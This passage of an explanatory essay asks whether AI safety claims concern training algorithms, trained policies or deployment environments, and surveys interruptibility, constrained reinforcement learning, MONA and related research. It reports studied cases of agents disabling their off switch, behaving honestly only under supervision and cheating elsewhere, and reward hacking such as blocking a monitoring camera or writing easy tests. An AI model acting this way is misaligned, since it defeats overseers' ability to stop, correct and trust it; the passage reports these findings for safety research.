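# Is AI Safety a Property of the Algorithm, the Trained Policy or the Deployment Environment?

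## What a safety claim says and what it can be about

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of the field's work involves safety claims, which are statements that the harm an AI does will stay below some level. A company makes one when it releases a chatbot or puts a driverless taxi on the road, and a mathematician makes one by proving that a learning method will rarely produce a dangerous controller.

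These people are talking about different things. The mathematician's claim is about the procedure that trains an AI. The company may mean the trained AI itself, or that AI running in a particular product with particular filters and permissions. An AI can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another.

### Policy, algorithm, environment, system

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own decisions. A *policy* is a fixed rule that maps what an AI observes to what it does. A *learning algorithm*, in the broad sense, is the whole procedure that turns a random starting point into a trained policy. It consists of the objective, the data, the training environments and the rule for updating the policy. The *deployment environment* is everything the policy interacts with when in use, including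 users, tools, permissions, networks, other software and institutions. A *system* is the policy together with its prompts, tools, safeguards and the people who operate it.

For example, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) set out to automatically improve insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The policy is a rule for how much insulin a person should inject before a meal. The learning algorithm takes a record of days on which an initial rule was used and returns a new rule. The deployment environment is the patient, including their meals and metabolism, although the experiment used a detailed metabolic simulator instead. The harm to avoid is hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar. A full system would also include the syringe or pump, the glucose meter and the doctor who checks the readings. A dose that suits one person can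 endanger another, so whether the rule is safe depends on who receives the insulin.

A language model's policy is its neural network's weights, the many numbers set by training, and people usually call it "the model". *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and submits it through the employer's software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. A harness supplies instructions and guardrails, such as a rule never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Tools connect the model to email or expense software, and without them it could read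 a receipt but not file it. The environment covers where the agent runs and which files and websites it can reach. The data available to the same agent and the stakes of its actions differ between a corporate laptop inside a company network and a personal phone.

Other writers define these terms differently, especially "system". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with components such as a user interface or a content filter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI system" for the whole deployed arrangement of people and machines, including review processes, procurement practices and the incentives of the institutions involved. "Algorithm" is ambiguous too. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to any set of rules that lets an AI system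 process data and perform tasks, which covers both a trained model and the procedure that trained it.

Tools and safeguards appear above in both the system and the environment because their place depends on the claim. A content filter is part of the environment if the claim is about the model, and part of the system being assessed if the claim is about the product. More generally, *AI Safety* (2026) states that the object of assurance may be a model alone or an agent with its own guardrails, and that once someone adds a layer of monitoring, the whole assembly can become the object of assurance one level up. Either boundary is acceptable if whoever makes the claim sets it beforehand and keeps it fixed.

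### Safety, and three things that resemble it

Engineers have a settled definition of safety. It appears in *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish for people who draft standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a risk is tolerable if it is acceptable in a given context under society's current values.

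A safe product can still hurt someone. ISO/IEC note that the public tends to misunderstand "safe" as protected from all hazards, when every product carries some risk. They discourage the word and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". They also ask designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that anyone familiar with human behaviour could predict. If users predictably ignore the manual, a developer cannot defend a safety claim by blaming them for it.

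AI researchers define safety less consistently. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, records no single concise definition. Participants' definitions ranged from keeping a small drone from hitting the ceiling to avoiding catastrophic failure, but they agreed that safety depends on context. For example, water spilled by a robot only makes a puddle in a laboratory but can do real harm in the home of a person who needs assistance.

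*Reliability* is the property that people most often mistake for safety. A component is reliable if it performs as specified and seldom fails. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with a tank of flammable gas, an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety emerges only at the level of whole systems. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A thinner, less reliable tank can be safer if it has a valve that releases gas early. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A model that forecasts weather for aviation can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, as long as the arrangements around it keep a bad forecast from becoming a hazard.

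*Security* is harder to separate from safety because writers define the difference in two ways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes them by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, and security keeps hostile surroundings from harming the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the harm is intended, using the analogy of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Likewise, a self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to remote hacking.

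The two ways of separating safety from security usually agree, but not always. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software. This is a safety matter by Khlaaf's test, because the system harms the world outside it, but a security matter for Lin and colleagues, because the attack is deliberate. Singhal (2026) adds in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety is judged against the risk society will tolerate, and security against a policy the system's owner writes. The simplest way to measure harm is to count it regardless of who initiated it, and to treat attackers as part of the environment.

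*Alignment* concerns what an AI tends to do, rather than what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with people's intentions, values or norms. Khlaaf argues that this makes alignment a kind of system requirement, a statement of what the system is for, and that safety is a separate requirement. Her example is a self-driving car. "Take the appropriate lane for the coming turn" is a system requirement. The safety requirement is that the car not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could take every turn its owner intended and still repeatedly violate the safety requirement. Conversely, a badly aligned model harms nobody if it has no tools and no readers.

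### Three forms of claim

Let R(π, E) be the expected harm when policy π runs in environment E. This follows engineering usage, as in the glossary *Definitions*, which defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm. The units depend on the case, for example harmful acts per 10,000 tasks or deaths per year. Let ε be the tolerable level of expected harm in the same units.

A **policy claim** is the statement that a fixed policy π satisfies R(π, E) ≤ ε for every environment E in a stated class. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that "AI System X" is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". This is a policy claim if "AI System X" means a particular model, and the approved enterprise environments are the class. Engineers working on self-driving cars call such a class the operational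 design domain, meaning the stated conditions of road, weather and use within which they claim the car is safe. Khlaaf proposes defining such a domain for AI in general, arguing that a general-purpose model without one has too many applications for anyone to assess. The class also needs to be wide enough, because a policy claim doesn't cover environments outside it. Kroll and colleagues warn that designers' assumptions can easily describe fewer behaviours than the real system can reach.

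An **environment claim** is the statement that, for a fixed environment E, R(π, E) ≤ ε for every π in a stated class of policies. For example, an engineer who disconnects a computer from all networks and puts a guard at the door may claim that no program of a certain kind can do much damage from inside, however it was trained. Here the risk is that the class of policies leaves out a program clever enough to persuade the guard.

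An **algorithm claim** concerns policies that do not exist yet. It is true if, with probability at least 1−δ over training runs, the resulting policy satisfies R(π, E) ≤ ε for every E in a stated class. Here δ is the share of runs that the claim allows to go wrong. The same procedure can yield different policies because the collected data, and often the starting point, vary by chance. Thomas and colleagues write the general form as Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ, where D is the training data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the policy it returns, and g is a measure of bad behaviour that rises above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable. Setting g to the largest value of R(π, E) − ε across the class gives the algorithm claim. They point out that such a condition limits which algorithms are acceptable rather than which solutions are. They call algorithms that satisfy conditions of this kind *Seldonian*.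 *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

Any of these claims can be comparative. A developer who cannot set a value for ε may instead claim that the new version does no more harm than the old one. This replaces ε with R(π₀, E), where π₀ is the old policy. The algorithm in the insulin study, for example, is designed so that, with high probability, it will not return a dosing rule that makes hypoglycaemia more common than the initial rule did.

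Expected harm treats a rare catastrophe and a more common small accident as equal if their averages match. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives, as an example of unacceptable risk, a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. In expectation, a one-in-ten-million chance of 1,000 deaths equals a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a single death, but few people would regard the two alike. If the concern is catastrophe, R can instead stand for the probability of such an event, and all three forms of claim still apply.

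### An invented example

In this made-up example, a developer has a training procedure with two equally likely outcomes, run A and run B. Each produces a policy that could work either on an isolated machine or on a live network. The table gives harmful acts per 10,000 tasks, and the tolerable limit is 5.

| | Isolated machine | Live network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from run A | 1 | 2 |
| Policy from run B | 1 | 200 |

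A claim about a policy depends on the figures in that policy's row. The claim is true of the policy from run A in both environments, since neither figure exceeds 5. It is true of the policy from run B only if the class of environments is limited to the isolated machine and excludes the live network.

Each environment claim covers one column of the table. The claim for the isolated machine is true of both policies. The claim for the live network is false because one of the two policies reaches 200 there. The developer could make it true by limiting the class to the policy from run A, but it would then only restate part of the policy claim for run A.

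Whether the algorithm claim is true depends on which environments it covers. If it covers only the isolated machine, every run meets the limit, so the claim is true even with δ at zero. If it covers both environments, only half the runs meet it, so a promise of success in 95 per cent of runs would be false. The most a developer could truthfully promise is 50 per cent.

A limit on the average over runs would be a weaker guarantee. Suppose the worst figure in the table were 7 instead of 200. The average on the live network would then be 4.5, which is within the limit, but half of all runs would still produce a policy that exceeds it, so the algorithm claim would still be false at 95 per cent. Each recipient gets the policy from a single run, and anyone who gets the one from run B has a policy that exceeds the limit, whatever the average is.

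### What hangs on the choice

Each kind of claim needs its own tests. Suppose the developer holds one trained policy and does not know which run produced it. A behavioural evaluation runs the policy on chosen situations and records what it does. If the evaluation takes place only on the isolated machine, it cannot help the developer tell which run the policy came from, because both policies score 1 there and the odds stay even however long the test lasts. On the live network, 500 tasks would be enough, because the policy from run B would commit about ten harmful acts and the policy from run A would probably commit none. However, those ten acts would happen on a real network. Actual evaluators face a similar problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a persistent difficulty in inferring real-world risks from laboratory tests.

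Testing the algorithm claim means training repeatedly. To be 95 per cent confident, from test results alone, that fewer than one run in twenty goes wrong, a developer would need 59 successful runs in a row. That is feasible for a small controller but not for a language model that is very expensive to train even once. Testing an environment claim means putting the most dangerous policies in the class inside the environment and seeing what they manage to do.

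A regulator's approval also means something different for a procedure, a policy and an environment. A regulator who approves a procedure accepts in advance the policies it will produce, including the share δ that will be bad. One who approves a policy has to review it again whenever the developer retrains it. Approval of an environment lets the operator swap one policy for another within the class, but lapses if the environment changes, for example if someone connects it to a network. Even expert reviewers can have trouble determining which of these a safety claim is about. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to work covertly against the people in charge of it. The reviewers judged that in realistic use inside a company, the system that matters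 for safety includes more than the base model. They lacked a sufficient description of that system and had to construct one before they could proceed.

The choice determines where researchers put their effort. In the invented example, a better training procedure would make run B less likely. With better evaluation, the developer would know which policy training had produced. Tighter permissions and monitoring on the live network would reduce the figure of 200 without changing the policy.

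## What can be proved about a learning algorithm

Few proofs bound the harm from nearly every policy that a training algorithm produces. Most establish something narrower, such as which policy training would approach if it continued forever, or how far a single update can overshoot a limit. Each proof also includes an assumption about the environment, and the safety guarantee often depends largely on that assumption.

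### Agents that ignore their off switch

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and an operator who stops it usually reduces the reward it collects. If the agent keeps learning while people stop it, it may learn to prevent them, for example by disabling its stop button. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning algorithms avoid this.

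Their smallest example has two places. The agent can stay in the first for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to the second and earn 1 per step. A reward loses half its value with each step of delay, so staying is worth 1.8 in total and moving is worth 2. If an operator interrupts the agent on at least half of its visits to the second place, and each interruption wipes out the reward for that step, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will then learn to stay where it is, even though the operator meant only to override it from time to time.

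Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When the operator presses the button, the agent drops its learned policy π and follows a fixed interruption policy, such as standing still. The press takes effect with probability θ, so in state s the agent takes action a with probability

θ · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ) · π(a|s).

An algorithm is *safely interruptible* if the policy π it learns from this interrupted experience becomes, in the limit, as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even as θ rises towards 1. Such an agent ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek the button.

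One term in the update rule decides whether an algorithm has this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they adjust the entry as follows, where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on later rewards:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

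Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a_next)]

Q-learning values the new state, s′, by the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, a_next. If the operator forces the agent to stand still in s′, Sarsa records the low value of standing still, and the agent learns to avoid s′. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with a small change, replacing a_next with an action drawn from the agent's own learned policy, which is what the agent would have done if left alone.

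The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states, a route from every state to every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition conflicts with a dependable button, because an agent that always stops at the same spot never explores what lies beyond. So θ must approach 1 without reaching it. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of button presses after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more dependable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore.

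The second condition, that the agent can get from any state to any other, is harder to accept because it rules out permanent damage, which is the main reason for having an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. The theorem puts no limit on the harm an agent does before someone presses the button, so it falls well short of showing that safety is a property of the algorithm.

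Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested the prediction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using a small simulated warehouse. To reach its goal, a robot has to pass through a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which freezes it for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. A2C, an algorithm that, like Sarsa, learns from the actions it takes, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored interruptions as the theory predicts, but only after the researchers changed its code slightly to record the action the robot was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen. If the robot chose to go left but an interruption forced it up, recording "left" would have taught it that going left gets it stuck, and it would again have taken interruptions into account when learning the task.

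The advantage reversed in another of their tests. The robot can drink a flask of whisky for a small reward, but 90 per cent of its moves then become random and it struggles to reach a much larger reward. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule learned to walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues attribute the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or about a different one (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction does not predict the behaviour, which depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the limit. The paper compared four algorithms on versions of the two tests, including "Virtual Sarsa", which uses the same repair as Safe Sarsa; "Empirical Sarsa", which is ordinary Sarsa;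 and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that get the most reward.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

An off switch and a bottle of whisky both change what an agent does, but only the designer knows that the agent should ignore the switch and avoid the whisky. No algorithm does both, because each one either takes account of changes to the agent's actions or does not.

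In Langlois and Everitt's third test, an agent can do a task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to earn one more point. It can work in a simulation or, for higher stakes, in reality. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the job if the policy cheats there. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated in both places, and the supervisor kept catching them. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned less, but Langlois and Everitt argue that they are preferable here because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with them.

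### Training under a limit on harm

Safe interruptibility concerns what happens when people intervene. Another line of research puts the limit on harm into the training problem itself, by means of a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. A policy's expected cost is

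J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …],

where C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs of successive steps. The policy is acceptable if J_C(π) ≤ d. This is a policy claim for a single environment E, with J_C(π) as the expected harm R(π, E) and d as the tolerable level ε. The designer may also set several costs, each with its own limit.

The best-known algorithm with a guarantee for such problems is Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed for neural networks. It changes the policy in small steps. At each step it uses data from the current policy to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, then moves to the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within d. Two policies count as similar if their average KL divergence, a measure of how differently they choose actions, is no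 more than η. Because the new policy will encounter slightly different situations from the old one, its true cost can exceed the estimate. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2η) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

Here m is the largest change in expected cost, across all states, from taking a single action under the new policy instead of following the old one.

The usefulness of this bound depends heavily on γ, which sets how far ahead the costs count. If η = 0.01 and m = 0.1, for example, the excess is at most about 1.3 when γ is 0.9 and at most 140 when γ is 0.99. But if no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100, so every policy already satisfies a bound of d + 140. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a related method and reports the same loosening as γ approaches 1. Its bounds, like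 those for CPO, also leave out the error from estimating costs from a limited number of trials.

The working version of CPO also departs from the theorem by replacing the exact problem with a simpler approximation and adding a recovery procedure for when the policy has already broken the limit. It still kept costs close to the limit in the original experiments on simulated robots. The alternative, subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, was very sensitive to the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a four-legged robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

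Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced a harder test, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is a set of simulated environments in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards whose layout changes every episode. They compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which subtract a penalty from the reward and keep raising the penalty while the cost exceeds the limit. These methods aim to meet the limit by the end of training but don't guarantee meeting it before then. The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, scores 1.

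| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO, the only one of the four with a proved bound on each update, finished with more than half of the unconstrained algorithm's excess cost. The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. The proof about the idealised algorithm was therefore a poor guide to which program would behave better. These results do not refute the theorem, because the working software does not meet its conditions.

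Newer research still reports the same trade-off. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) finds that existing algorithms often exceed their cost limits by a wide margin during training, partly because they underestimate future costs. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that substantially reduces violations overall. But on a task in which a simulated car presses buttons, one version with a fixed penalty weight either exceeds the cost limit or loses most of its reward.

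Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to the cost limits themselves. Researchers often allow a total cost of 25 per episode in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, but no sensible designer would accept 25 collisions with people. Wagner and colleagues therefore set the limit at zero, and show that CPO can then get stuck. In their example, the agent earns its reward by going through a state where one action is safe and another is harmful. Early in training it sometimes picks the harmful one. The quickest way to reduce the cost is to avoid that state, so CPO never increases the probability of going there and the agent never benefits from learning the safe action. If the agent initially takes the rewarding route 10 per cent of the time, it can never earn more than 10 per cent of the best safe reward.

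Their own algorithm requires only a fraction of the possible cost reduction at each step, which leaves room to learn the safe action. They prove that in an idealised version with finitely many states, the cost falls to the lowest achievable level, which is zero if a harmless policy exists. For the practical version, they prove only that sufficiently small steps bring an improvement. They also assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations hurt nobody, so the guarantee carries over to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it.

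Someone also has to write the cost function. *CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark, penalizes a robot for hitting obstacles, speeding, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb or leaving a permitted area. A robot could follow all five rules and still knock over a lamp. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that a system can learn costs from human feedback just as it learns rewards, and that prohibitions probably transfer better between tasks. For example, "Do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their reply is plausible for harms that a sensor can detect, but less so for harms like misleading a customer, where people disagree about what counts as misleading.

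Even a good cost function covers only training conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises adding run-time monitoring and a conservative fallback policy, because the deployed policy will encounter disturbances and unusual cases that the training constraints did not cover.

### Mistakes that an agent can make only once

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions, some of which may be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, examines this risk for agents with *asymptotic optimality*, the guarantee that an agent will eventually act as well as possible in any environment from a very broad class. In the strong version, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero, while in the weak version only the average shortfall does. *A Strongly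 Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), by the same researchers, describes Inq, an agent that has the strong property in all computable environments as long as it plans over a limited horizon. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

An invented example shows why such a guarantee is dangerous. An agent earns 0.5 a day and has never pulled a certain lever. In one world, the lever permanently raises its income to 1 a day. In another, the lever destroys the agent. The two worlds look identical until the agent pulls the lever. If it never does, it falls short by 0.5 a day forever in the first world, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that has the guarantee in both worlds must therefore pull the lever eventually, even in the world where the lever destroys it.

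An agent can be destroyed without violating the guarantee, because the definition compares the reward it gets with the most it could still get from its present position. After its destruction, every policy gets the same reward, so the shortfall is zero. Orseau and Armstrong use the weak version of this definition in their most general theorem, which is about an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The theorem doesn't assume that every mistake is reversible, but it doesn't protect against irreversible ones either. The agent explores in bursts of random actions, and nothing in the proof prevents those actions from doing irreversible damage.

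Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. They then add a "No Heaven" assumption, which roughly excludes worlds where the agent can count on near-maximal reward forever and so has no reason to explore. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become impossible to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning it loses the ability to destroy itself.

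No company is likely to deploy a model that tries everything infinitely often, and the policy inside a product usually does not explore in this sense. The theorem still matters for proofs of safety, because anyone who wants an agent to learn to do well in an unfamiliar world without risking ruin has to supply some knowledge about that world from outside.

An agent could learn about dangers from a person who already knows them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They score it by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This measure is demanding because an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant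 rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm for cases where the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn by standard methods and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Its rate of questions and its extra risk compared with the mentor both fall towards zero over time.

The agent can ask the mentor about the lever instead of testing it. But the proof relies on the agent correctly judging how similar situations are, because it will not ask if it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. The mentor must also know the answer, which is reasonable to expect on a factory floor but doubtful when an AI takes on tasks that no person has done.

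Paul Christiano's essay "Low-stakes alignment" (2021) sets aside the problem of irreversible mistakes. Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a setting, developers can keep training the model while it is in use. If it starts to behave badly, they score the bad decisions and retrain it before much harm accumulates. The remaining problem is to find an objective that scores decisions correctly.

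Suppose it takes 200 bad decisions to notice and correct a fault. If each one is a poor product recommendation that costs a customer £2, the fault costs £400. If a single decision can delete a hospital's records, the same training procedure and rate of correction offer no useful protection. So "low-stakes" describes the environment, specifically how much damage a policy can do before people correct it. Christiano's definition also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control. That gets harder to ensure as the systems become more capable and people give them wider access.

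### Removing the incentive

The remaining arguments concern what training rewards. If training never rewards harmful behaviour, it has no tendency to produce that behaviour. These arguments usually don't require a list of hazards, so they are attractive when nobody can write one.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike consider a service that recommends articles and scores its algorithm on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The algorithm can improve its score by predicting better or by changing the users, for example by driving away those whose tastes are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. They call the incentive to cause it *hidden* if the algorithm does not act on it. The incentive can stay hidden when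 the algorithm learns only from how well each prediction matches the next click, because its training then does not reward it for affecting which users come back later.

A change to the training procedure can reveal an incentive to give up immediate reward for later reward. Krueger and colleagues built a test with two actions, one that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but raises the reward available at the next step. A learner that maximizes only immediate reward should always choose the first. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains several copies of the learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with variants of the best. Copies that gave up immediate reward for later reward did better overall, so the outer loop selected them, even though each copy's own objective still counted only immediate reward. Some ordinary Q-learners also failed the test.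 The learners passed when the researchers moved them between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of improving an environment went to a different learner.

*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies the same idea to *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to get away with something later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these because the later reward reinforces the earlier step. MONA trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, so any foresight in the agent's behaviour has to come from the overseer.

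In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes tests for a piece of code and then writes the code, and the reward depends on whether the code passes. Ordinary training teaches the model to write tests that are easy to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that the code passes easy tests every time and thorough ones 60 per cent of the time. Ordinary training then favours easy tests, by 1 to 0.6. Under MONA, the later pass has no effect on how the model learns to write tests. Suppose also that the overseer rates the easy tests at 0.2 and the thorough ones at 0.8. The model then learns to write thorough ones. In a second experiment, a simulated agent monitored by a camera is supposed to push only one box into a hole. Ordinary training teaches it to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushes in only one.

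MONA reduces performance because the agent cannot discover a good long-term plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. It also does not prevent hacks that succeed in a single step. If the overseer mistakenly rates the easy tests at 0.9, the model will write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they consider single-step hacks easier to deal with.

The protection also depends on keeping later outcomes out of the approval score. An overseer who waits to see whether the code passes and then adjusts the ratings restores the incentive that MONA removed. Judging by Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, a developer might also restore it by training twenty models with MONA and releasing the one whose code passes most often. Choosing a model this way selects for long-term reward even though no single training run does.

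*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes an AI design that rests on this kind of reasoning. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. The design, called Scientist AI, would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward it for accurate probabilities and never for the effects of its answers. It could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high.

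This argument is weakest for the recommender, because a predictor whose answers influence events can become more accurate by making events more predictable. The argument holds only if training never rewards the predictor for doing this, however many of its answers people act on. The guardrail raises a further problem because it affects the world by blocking actions, whether or not it has goals.

All these arguments concern what training reinforces. Removing a bad incentive does not rule out goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy earns its reward as intended throughout training but pursues something else in a new situation.

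### Research on algorithms and their assumptions

Basing safety on the learning algorithm first requires theorems about the algorithms that developers use. The interruptibility proofs cover Q-learning and Sarsa with a finite table of values, but developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly to make rewarded actions more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible. A2C, which trained the agent that pressed the button in the warehouse, is one of these algorithms. They also left open the case of a scheduled interruption, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. An agent facing a scheduled shutdown ought to take it into account and finish its work in time, which is the opposite of what their definition requires.

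Bounds need to hold after a realistic amount of training, with costs that the algorithm has estimated from data. A guarantee about the limit of infinite training provides little information about a model that a company releases after finite training.

Experiments on algorithms would also have to report failed runs more fully. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C's training sometimes collapsed. That was reasonable for comparing the results of successful training, but a claim about an algorithm concerns the share of runs that go wrong, so the discarded runs are the most informative. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment in Safety Gym, far fewer than the 59 straight successes calculated earlier.

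Checking the assumptions requires a different kind of research, much of it outside machine learning. To use the low-stakes argument, a developer needs to know which actions are irreversible, how much damage the policy could do in an hour, and how long people take to notice and retrain it. For MONA, an auditor would have to trace every path by which later results could affect the approval scores, including the developer's choice of which model to keep. Some checks are simple, such as finding out which action the program stores when a safety filter replaces the one the agent proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this check and lists training on the proposed action as a common cause of wrong value estimates. Rainbow also had to be trained on the substituted actions before it would ignore its off switch.

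## Why a training procedure does not settle what the trained policy does

Suppose a developer has proved an algorithm claim for the training method it uses, from assumptions that hold in practice. It is natural to infer that the algorithm is safe and so the policy it produced is safe too, just as someone who trusts the way a company makes aspirin takes a tablet without testing it.

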